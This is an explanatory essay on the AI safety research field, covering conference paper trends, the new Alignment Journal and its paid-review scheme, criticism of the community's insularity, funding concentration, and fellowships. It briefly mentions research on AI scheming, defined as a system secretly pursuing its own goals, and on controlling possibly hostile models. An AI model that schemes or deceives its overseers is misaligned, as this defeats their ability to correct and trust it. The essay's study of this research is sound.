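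The most detailed objection was that it was too early to start a journal. The commenter argued that a journal exists mainly to certify good work, so it is of little use until it has some prestige. Meanwhile, the big AI conferences had begun to list safety among their subjects, so safety papers reached neutral or even mildly sympathetic reviewers. Researchers whose papers were accepted would then review for the conference the following year. The commenter recommended waiting one and a half to three years, until conferences were rejecting many excellent safety papers and more safety researchers had posts at top universities.

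The proposer replied that computer scientists are hired based on their conference papers, so the journal could publish longer versions of papers that a conference had already accepted. This would protect the careers of people whose work suited a conference, but it would not help researchers who write papers like "Logical Induction", for whom the journal was mainly intended.

Another commenter thought the plan was paradoxical because alignment researchers often chose topics that academics were neglecting, and academics neglected those topics because they had no prestige. If a journal made a topic respectable, the commenter argued, these researchers and their funders would probably move on to something else. The proposal did not lead to a journal at the time.

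### Safety papers at the main conferences

In 2026 a small research project used a language model to classify every paper accepted since 2019 at three leading machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. The model used titles and abstracts to sort the 55,794 papers into four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. It put 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, in the safety class.

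| Year | Papers classed as safety | Safety as a share of all papers | All papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 8.3% | 11,979 |

The conferences mostly accepted safety research that resembles ordinary machine learning. Interpretability, which tries to explain how a model arrives at its outputs, accounted for 657 papers, and methods of training models to behave as intended accounted for 457. Together with two categories of work on attacking models and making them resist attack, these made up nearly three-quarters of the total. Agent foundations, the theoretical study of goal-directed systems that includes "Logical Induction", still accounted for only 27 papers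 five years after the proposal that was meant to help it. The counts cannot show whether reviewers rejected such papers or researchers never submitted them.

The project also searched the full text of the safety papers for links to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. In 2019, five of the nine papers had such a link. In 2026, 150 of 954 did, or 16%. The researchers could not retrieve another 45 papers from 2026 because their titles had changed. Nine papers are too few for a reliable percentage, but about 600 of some 2,300 papers had a link over all eight years, so the share still fell from about a third before 2026. The specialised organisations published more every year, but most of the growth came from people outside them.

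Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in late 2025, is by far the most frequently acknowledged funder. It appears in 120 papers, about 5% of the total, compared with 10 for the Long-Term Future Fund and 8 for the Future of Life Institute. The search covered a fixed list of safety bodies, so a paper paid for by a national science agency would presumably count as having no backer. The researchers estimate that they missed about 10% of the links to organisations because they looked only at the first page and the beginning of the acknowledgements. Correcting for this would raise the 2026 figure to about 17%.

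The ranking of organisations depends on how papers are counted. If each paper counts only for the organisation that led the work, the mentoring programme MATS comes first with 48 papers and Google DeepMind has 42. If a paper counts for every organisation with at least one author on it, Google DeepMind has 107, OpenAI 74 and Anthropic 51.

It is harder to tell how much of the growth in safety papers is real. The model labelled only nine papers from 2019 as safety research, so it can't have wrongly included many that year. Mislabelling even 1% of the other papers would have raised the count to about 27. But such errors may have become more common, because many more papers now study chatbots that refuse requests or give false answers, and these are close to the boundary between safety and reliability. Some researchers may also have started calling the same work safety research, as scientists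 relabelled their work as nanotechnology once there was money for it.

The researchers did not score how much each paper might reduce the risk of catastrophe, because they found that language models judge this badly and people disagree about it. They also warn that much safety research appears only in workshops, preprints, reports and blog posts. Their figures are therefore better evidence of how far mainstream AI has taken up the subject than of the field's size.

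### What counts as AI safety

The 8.3% would be considerably higher if it included the papers on fairness and truthfulness. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that they should be counted. Under their definition, the Safety Conception, a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and use of AI systems.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini think most safety researchers would accept this definition if asked, but do not follow it in practice. Many use the term only for catastrophic risks from future systems, and others treat the field as a branch of safety engineering. Either habit makes work on bias, privacy or misinformation look marginal.

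Harding and Kirk-Giannini have two arguments for the broader definition. The first is that no sharp line separates research on present harms from research on future ones. For example, tests of a model's behaviour may miss both deception of its users and some kinds of discrimination that depend on how the model reaches its decisions, and studying the model's internal workings could help with both. The second is that funders and officials should judge each effort by the harm it would prevent, and a boundary between present and future harms makes that harder. They add that a field's boundaries affect who works together and whom politicians treat as experts, and that these effects grow once journals, conferences and funding bodies adopt the boundaries.

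This is good advice for a government choosing a panel of experts, but it is less useful to a journal editor, who needs reviewers able to check each paper. Someone who can check a proof about rational agents may know nothing about hiring software. The geneticists who founded the Environmental Mutagen Society kept cancer research out for a similar reason. A shared definition also wouldn't settle the main disagreement over priorities, because researchers who agree that harm is what matters still disagree about how likely a catastrophe is.

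Two newer conferences cover more than core alignment research. The IEEE's Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML), which first met in 2023, covers privacy and fairness as well as attacks on models. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) held its first conference in Paris in February 2025. It brings together people who work on present harms and people who worry about future systems, which is close to what Harding and Kirk-Giannini want.

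### The Alignment Journal

The journal that finally appeared, the Alignment Journal, has a much narrower scope. Its managing editors, Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay, announced it in early 2026 as a venue for work that needs more rigorous assessment than a blog post gets but has little chance of acceptance at a machine learning conference. They wanted to begin with foundational research, meaning theory, concepts and experiments that bear on them.

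The Alignment Journal seeks papers with claims whose importance "survives the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark", according to its published scope. A theorem would qualify, as would a conceptual argument "precise enough to be wrong". Editors reject several common kinds of paper without review, including new benchmarks and interpretability studies that only report what was found inside a model. The rule on interpretability probably excludes much of the work in that area, which is the largest safety topic at the conferences. For now, the journal is also unlikely to consider papers on ethics, governance or AI's effects on society.

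To be accepted, an article must be correct, improve understanding of intelligent systems, and be the most valuable thing that at least some alignment researchers could read at the moment. The last condition is stricter than that of *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, which requires only that some readers would be interested. The editors also invite negative results, including attempts to formalise an idea that failed for a clear reason.

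Eight senior editors make the scholarly decisions. They include Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT, Andrew Saxe of University College London and Benjamin Van Roy of Stanford, and Vanessa Kosoy and Daniel Murfet, who work at independent research organisations. The seven advisers include Paul Christiano, who originated the training of language models with human feedback, and the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026. Their reputations partly make up for the new journal's lack of prestige. Well-known editors also helped JMLR, though many of them came from the board of an established journal.

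The journal has no commercial publisher. A non-profit organisation called Principles of Intelligence handles its money and legal affairs until the journal can become independent. The senior editors appoint and remove one another, whereas the members of the IACR elect their society's leaders. An adviser can act as ombudsman for complaints against the editors.

The journal's funding for its first year comes from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools gifts from several donors, and a smaller contribution from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. NTT Research, part of a Japanese telecommunications group, provides in-kind support. When a reader asked about possible support from AI companies, one of the organisers answered that the risk of bias would outweigh the benefit. AI companies still have some influence without funding the journal, because Van Roy and two of the advisers work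 at Google DeepMind and Tsimerman works at OpenAI.

### Paid reviewers and public summaries

Most journals pay reviewers nothing and keep their names secret. The Alignment Journal planned to pay them roughly $500 to $2,000 a paper and to publish their names by default if the paper was accepted. One draft of the pay scale worked like this:

- $100, plus $20 for each page of the paper;
- double that amount if the review is excellent;
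- $100 more for each week before a four-week deadline;
- $300 more for writing a public summary of the review.

A reviewer who delivered an ordinary review of a 20-page paper a week early would earn $600. One who delivered an excellent review of the same paper two weeks early and also wrote the summary would earn $1,500.

The organisers thought it reasonable to spend about $3,000 a paper on reviewers. JMLR ran for years on about $6.50 an article because its reviewers worked for free. At $3,000 a paper, NeurIPS would have spent more than $60 million on reviewers for its 21,000 submissions in 2025, so paying reviewers at this rate suits a small journal with generous donors.

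The organisers list several risks of paying reviewers. Reviewers might argue with editors over whether a review was excellent, and editors might favour their friends. Academics elsewhere might see the payments as a way for researchers to pocket charitable money. Some reviewers, including most who work for government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, cannot accept payment. The organisers planned to let them give the fee to a charity, but expected this to be a weaker incentive.

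Reviewers for the proceedings of ODYSSEY, a 2025 alignment conference, could earn $200 for a useful review, $400 for an excellent one and $100 for a summary, at a total cost of about $850 a paper. The first reports arrived promptly, but reviewers were slower to answer the authors' replies after the conference. This hints that payment should depend on the whole exchange and not just on the first report. The prompt reports are weak evidence that payment works, because the conference had its own deadlines and nobody compared the paid reviewers with unpaid ones.

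The public summary, which the organisers first called a "reviewer abstract", appears beside the authors' own abstract. In it, one reviewer explains in a few paragraphs what the paper achieves, where it is weak, how it relates to earlier work and who should read it. Authors who cannot accept the wording may withdraw the paper. The summaries caused very little conflict at ODYSSEY.

ICLR already publishes complete reviews, but the journal's organisers think that reviewers and authors are less honest and more defensive in public, and that a long argument between them is a poor guide for readers. A drawback of the organisers' own arrangement is that it leaves no public record when the journal rejects a paper. They also admit that an anonymous reviewer could still get a good paper rejected unfairly.

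They chose a journal over a conference partly because they wanted reviewers from neighbouring disciplines, and conferences recruit reviewers from among their authors. They also expected deadlines to produce careless reviews. The Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026) gave a related reason in October when it replaced its single annual deadline with year-round submissions. When every paper arrives at once, editors have to choose whichever reviewers are available, and those reviewers may not know the subject.

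### What language models could do for reviewers

The managing editors hope to shorten the work with language models. Editors will first receive a machine-generated list of errors that an expert could check quickly. If the lists prove accurate, the system may later send a flawed paper straight back to its authors, who could resubmit it after considering the criticism. The Alignment Journal is also developing software to suggest reviewers. Using software for this carries little risk, because an editor can ignore a bad suggestion, and it is particularly useful in a field whose potential reviewers are spread across mathematics, philosophy and computer science.

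Authors and reviewers may use language models as they like. The journal may also buy a specialised machine review of each paper, for about $30, and give it to reviewers after they submit their own reports, so that it does not influence their first judgement.

Some evidence from large conferences suggests that AI reviewing tools help. AAAI's 2026 conference gave each of its 22,977 fully reviewed submissions one clearly labelled AI review, with no score or recommendation, for less than $1 a paper. In 5,834 survey responses, people rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine measures, most clearly for finding technical errors. About 47% of reviewers said the AI reviews raised points that people would struggle to notice, while 49% said they missed things that people would catch. Only 14% said the AI review had changed their assessment of a paper. The AI reviews were weakest at judging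 whether a paper was new and important, which is the judgement needed by a journal that accepts only the most valuable work.

In 2025, ICLR instead used a model to check more than 20,000 randomly chosen reviews and privately suggest improvements to the reviewers, for example where a comment was vague or already addressed in the paper. Of the reviewers who received suggestions, 27% revised their reviews. People who compared the two versions without knowing which was which preferred the revised one 89% of the time. These results do not show whether ICLR accepted better papers, since better reviews do not necessarily lead to better decisions. The Alignment Journal may try something similar, with an editor checking the suggestions first.

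Other people have gone further. *Mirror*, a journal of interpretability, publishes research that language models have carried out and written up themselves.

The Alignment Journal began by inviting a few authors to submit. On 22 October, MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* that it was open to submissions from everyone. That month, its front page listed four papers under review and none published. Together, the four papers needed nine reviewers and had three. Any researcher can volunteer to review through the website, but these are early signs that paying reviewers does not fill the places immediately.

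One of the four papers shows what the editors are looking for. It considers a panel of AI systems that vote on what another AI system may do, when no panel member can be trusted individually. It proves conditions under which the owner is still safe. In the simplest case, the owner's interests are the sum of two panel members' interests. Any proposal that benefits both members must then benefit the owner, so it is safe to require both to approve. The result does not depend on any particular model, and a conference reviewer looking for better benchmark scores might see little in it.

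The managing editors acknowledged at the outset that the journal could fail, for instance by becoming a bottleneck where researchers compete for status. They have promised to publish figures on turnaround times, reviewers' workloads and authors' satisfaction, and to continue only if the community finds it useful.

### Insularity and speed

Besides the lack of a journal, critics of AI safety research complain that a small, close community produces the research, judges it and recruits the next generation. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues at Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, made this case in 2024, arguing that people interested in effective altruism, the long-term future and existential risk had merged into one "epistemic community" with shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge.

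Ahmed and colleagues examined four of the AI safety community's activities: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. Each spreads the community's ideas and adds to the evidence for them. A student might join a reading group, become convinced that AI threatens humanity, take a job at an AI company and read papers from the forums in the evenings. Ahmed and colleagues think this matters because the community's claims now influence journalists and governments.

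Much of this description would fit other young fields. The phage group also recruited through personal contact and shared a strong sense of purpose, and iGEM won over students before they had chosen a discipline. When a field recruits believers, their results can still be right, but it becomes more important for someone else to check them.

Critics quoted in Transformer give examples of problems in AI safety research. Researchers in natural language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the algorithms inside a neural network, ignore the academic literature and reinvent existing methods. A 2025 paper on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, compared the research to attempts about 50 years ago to teach language to apes, when hopeful scientists read too much into the animals' behaviour. It also pointed out that a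 small, overlapping group wrote most of the papers on scheming, and that its members already expected very powerful AI soon.

Companies also screen their own research. A former OpenAI employee described policy, communications and legal staff checking papers closely before publication, mostly for how they would look. A former researcher there said that claims about AI's benefits had to meet a much lower standard than claims about its dangers. These accounts are anonymous and concern only one company, but if a company withholds a paper, outside reviewers cannot correct for its absence.

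The usual defence of skipping peer review is that AI moves too fast for it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, said that even the quickest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is like three years anywhere else. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that a person who expects human-level AI within two years may feel there is no time for writing.

Hobbhahn's argument is strong for tests of a new model, which may be out of date before the reviews arrive, but much weaker for a theorem or a general method that people will use on later models. It also supports publishing before review more than avoiding review, since authors can post a preprint and submit the paper on the same day. The Alignment Journal requires a public preprint partly for this reason, and its organisers hope eventually to publish papers about a month after submission. Faster publication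 would not address Hilton's complaint, which was about the time it takes to write a paper that strangers can follow.

In 2023 Krueger listed the reasons that safety researchers outside universities gave for not publishing in the usual machine learning venues. Besides lack of time, they said that nobody wanted to and that they did not know how to write such papers. They also said that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them, which comes close to conceding the critics' point.

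Crane distinguished an invisible college from a closed school partly by whether members also publish and take criticism outside the group. By that test the safety community has become more open, because the big conferences accepted 150 papers with links to its organisations and funders in 2026, up from five in 2019. But over the whole period, only 2% of the safety papers they accepted were on scheming and deception (34 papers), controlling models that may be hostile (9) or models that researchers had deliberately made misbehave (5). These are among the subjects where critics most fear that researchers will find what they expect. The Alignment Journal accepts rigorous experiments on misalignment in advanced models, but if its editors recruit reviewers mainly from the Alignment Forum, the same people will be checking one another's work.

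## Who pays for AI safety research and who makes a career in it

Coefficient Giving supplies more than half of the charitable money for AI safety and is the funder named most often in the acknowledgements of safety papers at the main conferences. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical research, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone.

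Recipients will spend much of this funding over several years. Coefficient's grantmakers recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be hostile, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. The largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

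Coefficient usually finds recipients through its own research rather than through applications, and a typical grant now needs only one approval besides that of the grantmaker who investigated it. Twelve days after first speaking with the founder Jacob Tsimerman, it approved $10 million for his institute to bring top mathematicians into AI safety. ARPA's managers funded AI with similar freedom in the 1960s, and those they funded had little protection when the agency's priorities changed.

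The table gives estimates from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), in millions of dollars, with the number of staff each funder has working on AI safety.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 | 70 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 | 13 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | 2 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | 8 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 | 8 |
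| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | 2 |
| Five smaller funds | 19 | 30 | 6 |
| Total | 554 | 1,780 | 109 |

Many of these numbers are best guesses from public information. The bulletin's 2025 figure for Coefficient is higher than Coefficient's own, probably because the bulletin defines the field differently. Two of the smaller funds have no forecast for 2026.

### If the largest funder left

Without Coefficient, charitable funding in 2025 would have been $154 million, or about 30% of the actual total if Coefficient's own figure is right. Based on forecasts for 2026, $780 million would remain without Coefficient, or 44% of the total, which is more than all these funders, including Coefficient, gave in 2025.

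This estimate assumes that if Coefficient stopped funding the field, the other funders would neither stop too nor replace its money. It also assumes that their forecasts are accurate and that no dollar is counted twice, which is not quite true because some of these funds give to one another. The estimate leaves out governments, universities and the companies' own teams.

Two of the forecasts are doubtful. Longview, which advises wealthy donors, moved about $177 million in the first half of 2026, and the bulletin doubles that for the full year. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, began with $100 million of grants for life sciences, according to Zaremba in *Resilience in the age of AI*. The foundation's AI programme also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people. Leaving out the OpenAI Foundation and counting only what Longview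 had moved by June leaves about $360 million, close to what Coefficient alone committed in 2025.

The total also doesn't show how hard it would be to rescue particular organisations. Redwood's grant is at least $35 million a year, more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund expects to give to all its recipients in 2026. Another donor would need staff as well as money, and Coefficient employs nearly two-thirds of the people in the table. Grants that run for two or three years would at least give recipients time to look for other support.

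AI safety only partly meets Snodin and Kinniment's requirement of consistent funding from diverse sources. Coefficient's share of the field's charitable funding is forecast to fall from about 70% in 2025 to 56% in 2026. Both figures are lower than the military's share of federal AI funding in the 1980s, which was about 85%. But most of the forecast drop depends on donors who have given on this scale for a year or less.

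### Government grants and donated computing

Governments give outside researchers much smaller sums. The largest scheme is the Alignment Project, run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models. In February 2026 it awarded its first grants to 60 projects in eight countries from a fund of £27 million, of which OpenAI supplied £5.6 million, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The institute had received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions and shortlisted 101. About one application in 13 succeeded, and the average grant was roughly £450,000.

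In February the government promised a second round of funding from *The Alignment Project*, run by the UK AI Security Institute. By August the project was closed to applications, and the institute wrote on the project's website that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. A single round can pay for a project, but a professor deciding whether to take on doctoral students in a new subject needs to know whether there will be money in three years. CIFAR funded its neural network researchers for at least five years at a time.

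CIFAR also backs the Alignment Project, along with UK Research and Innovation, the main British science funder, and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds riskier work. The other contributors include Canadian and Australian government bodies, charities, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. The UK AI Security Institute has smaller programmes of its own. According to its *Grants*, it selected 20 projects on risks to society's critical systems and opened a Challenge Fund with grants of £50,000 to £200,000. The fund normally pays monthly in arrears, which is easier for a university than for a new non-profit with no reserves. US federal agencies have shown little interest in alignment research, so most organisations outside AI companies turn to private donors, according to Transformer.

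The largest recent pledge to British researchers is of computing rather than cash. CNA's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research* reports that on 14 October 2026 the chipmaker pledged computing worth $50 million a year for five years. At its stated value, each year's computing is worth more than the Alignment Project's entire first round. Most of it will go to the wider British safety and security research community through Nvidia's partner cloud companies, and Nvidia names three university groups that will share the rest.

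Safety researchers need computing because experiments on large models are expensive, but they can't use it to pay a postdoctoral researcher. Nvidia also sets the price used to value its gift. Nvidia reserves the computing for research on the safety and security of AI agents, but one of the named groups works on helping AI systems learn and adapt, and another works on new open-source designs. Some of the computing could therefore support work that makes AI more capable as well as safer.

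### From a student group to a fellowship

Many people enter AI safety through a university group or an introductory course, such as one run by the training organisation BlueDot Impact. According to a commenter on Clay's *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised* (2025), those who want to do research typically then apply for a paid full-time fellowship, are probably rejected, join a part-time project with a mentor, and apply again, usually while still at university.

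AI safety fellowships now take a very large number of people for such a young field. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Zurek (2026) expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish one in 2026, although many programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Some people take more than one fellowship, so the number of new researchers will be smaller than this.

The best-known programme is MATS, which pairs early-career researchers with mentors at AI companies, non-profits and government institutes. About 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 programme and about 120 received offers (MATS, 2026). It now runs three programmes a year instead of two. The one starting in January 2027 offers $6,400 a month plus housing, meals and travel (MATS Research, 2026). Fellows on technical projects can also spend up to $16,000 a month on computing.

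MATS has supported more than 500 researchers since late 2021, and they have co-written over 160 papers. MATS reports that about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security and about 10% have helped to found an organisation or research team, including Apollo Research. These are good results, but they don't show how much MATS contributed. The one in 18 applicants who get in are able and determined, and many would have found a way into the field without it. Alumni who are doing well are also more likely to answer surveys, as MATS (2026) acknowledges of its 2025 survey.

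When MATS chose its fellows for summer 2026, it put about 63 other applicants on a waiting list. Many of them must have been nearly as strong as the last people to receive offers, so following up both groups in three years would be a much fairer test of what the fellowship adds.

The selection analysis suggests that chance plays a large part near the cut-off. Details from the application forms explained at most about a quarter of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows. A timed coding test helped predict who got into three successive programmes, but did not predict the mentors' ratings. This is partly because MATS had already rejected most people with low scores, and a test looks less useful among people who passed it. But if the remaining differences in score meant so little, MATS probably turned away many applicants who would have done just as well.

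### After the fellowship

Fellows often struggle to find a job because organisations have too few experienced people to supervise them. In late 2025 MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leaders and funders. They described a vicious circle in which senior researchers can each guide only a few juniors, so organisations hire people who need little guidance, and juniors then have few places to gain the experience they need to supervise others.

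Employers put most weight on having worked with a candidate or on a recommendation from a researcher they trust. A fellowship is therefore valuable even to someone who learns little from it, because a known mentor can vouch for them. This preference also favours people who already know trusted researchers, which contributes to the insularity that critics complain about.

AI may make the shortage worse. The managers told MATS Research that experienced engineers get more out of AI coding tools because they notice badly designed code. The managers also expected to need fewer junior people for technical work within two to five years. A field that stops hiring juniors will have less supervision to do, but it will eventually have fewer senior researchers.

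*A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines* describes people who have the skills and want the work, but eventually leave for other fields because they need a job. But Coefficient says there are more promising projects than people to work on them. Both can be true if the projects need leaders and most applicants are beginners.

A doctorate is a slower way to get that experience. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, told Transformer that safety is a "super, super hot topic" and that universities have plenty of students for it. But the average doctoral stipend in computer science is about a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI. Many researchers also believe they need a company's access to the newest models. David Krueger thinks this belief is partly mistaken, because some company employees have little more access than academics.

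A 2025 headcount found roughly 620 technical safety researchers, about 125 of them in university groups. Most of these groups formed around one professor, and many of their members are presumably students or postdocs on temporary funding. Safety researchers at non-profits usually depend on the next grant, whereas those with permanent posts in computer science are paid partly to teach, as AI professors were when DARPA lost interest in the field.

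Research staff at AI companies try out new ideas, while other engineers build safety measures into products without making the model worse at coding or following instructions. The managers said that people cannot study this engineering work outside a leading AI company. Companies usually fill these engineering jobs from their own staff, so a fellowship rarely leads directly to one.

### How many people work in the field

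The most detailed headcount, from September 2025, has an estimated 600 full-time workers in technical AI safety research and 500 in governance, policy and advocacy, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. Its compiler found the organisations through web searches, partly with an AI research tool, and based the staff estimates on their websites.

The total of 1,100 leaves out people who work on safety at organisations that don't use the label, including many academics, and it misses many Chinese groups. Among the large companies, it includes 40 technical staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, but no policy staff at Anthropic. It lists 10 people at one Berkeley centre, where a researcher put the technical staff at about 18.

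Other errors inflate the count. Apart Research is listed twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. A Cambridge centre is listed with 25 people, but one of its members said that perhaps a quarter of the centre's work concerned risks from advanced AI. The omissions are probably larger than the double counting, since whole universities and countries are missing.

No equally detailed count exists for 2026. In an online comment from early that year or before, MATS co-director Ryan Kidd estimated that the field had 2,000 to 4,000 full-time workers, but he did not explain how he reached that range (Kidd). Zurek looked for a reliable estimate in the spring and found none. If technical staff had kept growing at the 21% annual rate in the 2025 count, there would be about 750 by late 2026. Kidd's range therefore implies a broader definition or much faster growth. Some growth has been fast, at least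 in Britain, where the AI Security Institute says it has recruited more than 100 technical staff, compared with 50 in the 2025 count.

Even if Kidd's highest figure is right, the number of fellowships ending in 2026 is at least half the size of the existing workforce. The field would have to grow very quickly to employ most of the fellows.

### Training for research and little else

Clay argued in August 2025 that the training produces the wrong mix of people. Clay had been through a selective programme for school-leavers and then spent six months applying unsuccessfully for fellowships. Of the more than 20 full-time fellowships Clay knew of, only three were for people who did not want to do research, and each accepted at most 2% of applicants. Yet a survey of 25 leaders in effective altruism had found that leadership, policy expertise and media work were the most valuable skills to recruit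 for.

Clay thinks the research fellowships act as a filter for the whole field. Employers trust people who have completed one, so former researchers end up running organisations or lobbying politicians, which may be only their second-best skill. Someone who narrowly misses a fellowship might have been outstanding at government work but never gets the chance to show it.

A commenter with long experience of hiring disagreed. The commenter would choose a former researcher over a professional manager with a business degree, because a researcher can learn to manage people but a manager can't be taught enough technical understanding to set priorities. A former civil servant agreed with the commenter. Their argument is convincing for research team leaders, but it applies much less to heads of finance or press officers, who are also hard to hire.

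Zurek found that openings for generalists often attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations. Organisations want people with both professional experience and a commitment to the cause, but mostly find committed beginners or experienced people who don't care much about AI safety. Without a head of operations, an organisation may be unable to hire several more researchers. Zurek had been in the field for only four months and relied heavily on what MATS and Coefficient publish, but also interviewed five senior operations staff.

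Training has begun to change. Zurek counted 15 to 20 fellowships for governance and policy in 2026, although a broader definition may explain part of the difference from Clay's figure. MATS added a track for founders and field-builders that autumn (MATS Research, *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship*, 2026). Operations staff still have few ways to enter the field, partly because a careless beginner can harm an organisation more when handling payroll than when working on a research project.

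### Dependence on the AI industry

AI companies employ safety researchers, give money to outside projects and control access to the most advanced models. If Coefficient stopped funding the field, these companies could probably keep a good deal of safety research going. That would help the field sustain itself, but the research would not necessarily be useful. Critics worry that the companies would mainly pay for research that suits them.

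A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that the company's review of papers affects research long before anyone writes one, because people avoid projects they expect the company to block. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, remembers being fairly well insulated from commercial pressure but thinks that would be harder now.

Companies can also influence what outsiders study. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, attributes the popularity of mechanistic interpretability to the views of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers associated with them. Transformer criticizes "safety-washing", in which a company warns that AI could be catastrophic and then uses its safety research to argue that it should be allowed to build the technology first. Some people trained in safety research also move to other work at the companies. In the 2024 survey *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*,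 two respondents described jobs at Anthropic in pretraining, the stage at which a model acquires most of its abilities. That is very few people, and one of them also worked on alignment.

The case for company research is that some of it can't be done anywhere else. Outsiders cannot test a safety measure inside a product they have no access to, and a measure only protects people if it is built into a product. Independent researchers who knew little about the newest models might be less useful than researchers with conflicts of interest who understood them.

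The companies answer the objection mainly by funding research at arm's length. OpenAI says its foundation will support independent testing, stronger industry standards and basic research, but Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, is in charge of this work. The Alignment Project offers more protection because it combines the companies' money with money from governments and charities.

Some charitable donors also have ties to the AI industry. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, who provide most of Coefficient's money, were early investors in Anthropic. They moved their stake into a non-profit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. This removes one motive for favouring the company, but the non-profit will still have more to give away if Anthropic does well.

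Much more of this money may be coming. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, a pledge worth $112 billion at the price in the company's November 2026 stock market launch. Nine months earlier, it was worth $37.8 billion at the company's lower valuation, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*. Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, and it matches its employees' gifts of shares.

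None of this is income for AI safety yet. The pledges cover every kind of cause, and many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until the spring of 2027. The historian Benjamin Soskis told the Associated Press that few technology executives have managed to give their fortunes away. But if 1% of the founders' pledge went to AI safety in one year, it would roughly match the total Coefficient expected to commit in 2026.

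The funding is therefore less diverse than the number of funders suggests. A fall in the value of AI companies would reduce what the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees could give at the same time. It might also lead companies to cut their own safety teams. The estimate of what would remain without Coefficient assumes that the other funders carry on as planned, so it does not cover this case.

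More funders would still help researchers whose work one donor dislikes. Zurek points out that Coefficient rules out entire categories of projects because of constraints on its own position, so promising work can go unfunded even when Coefficient has plenty of money. In cryptography, Leonard Adleman could turn to the National Science Foundation for funding instead of the NSA. The closest equivalent for a safety researcher whose results embarrass an AI company is a public science agency. OpenAI supplied about a fifth of the money in the Alignment Project's first round.
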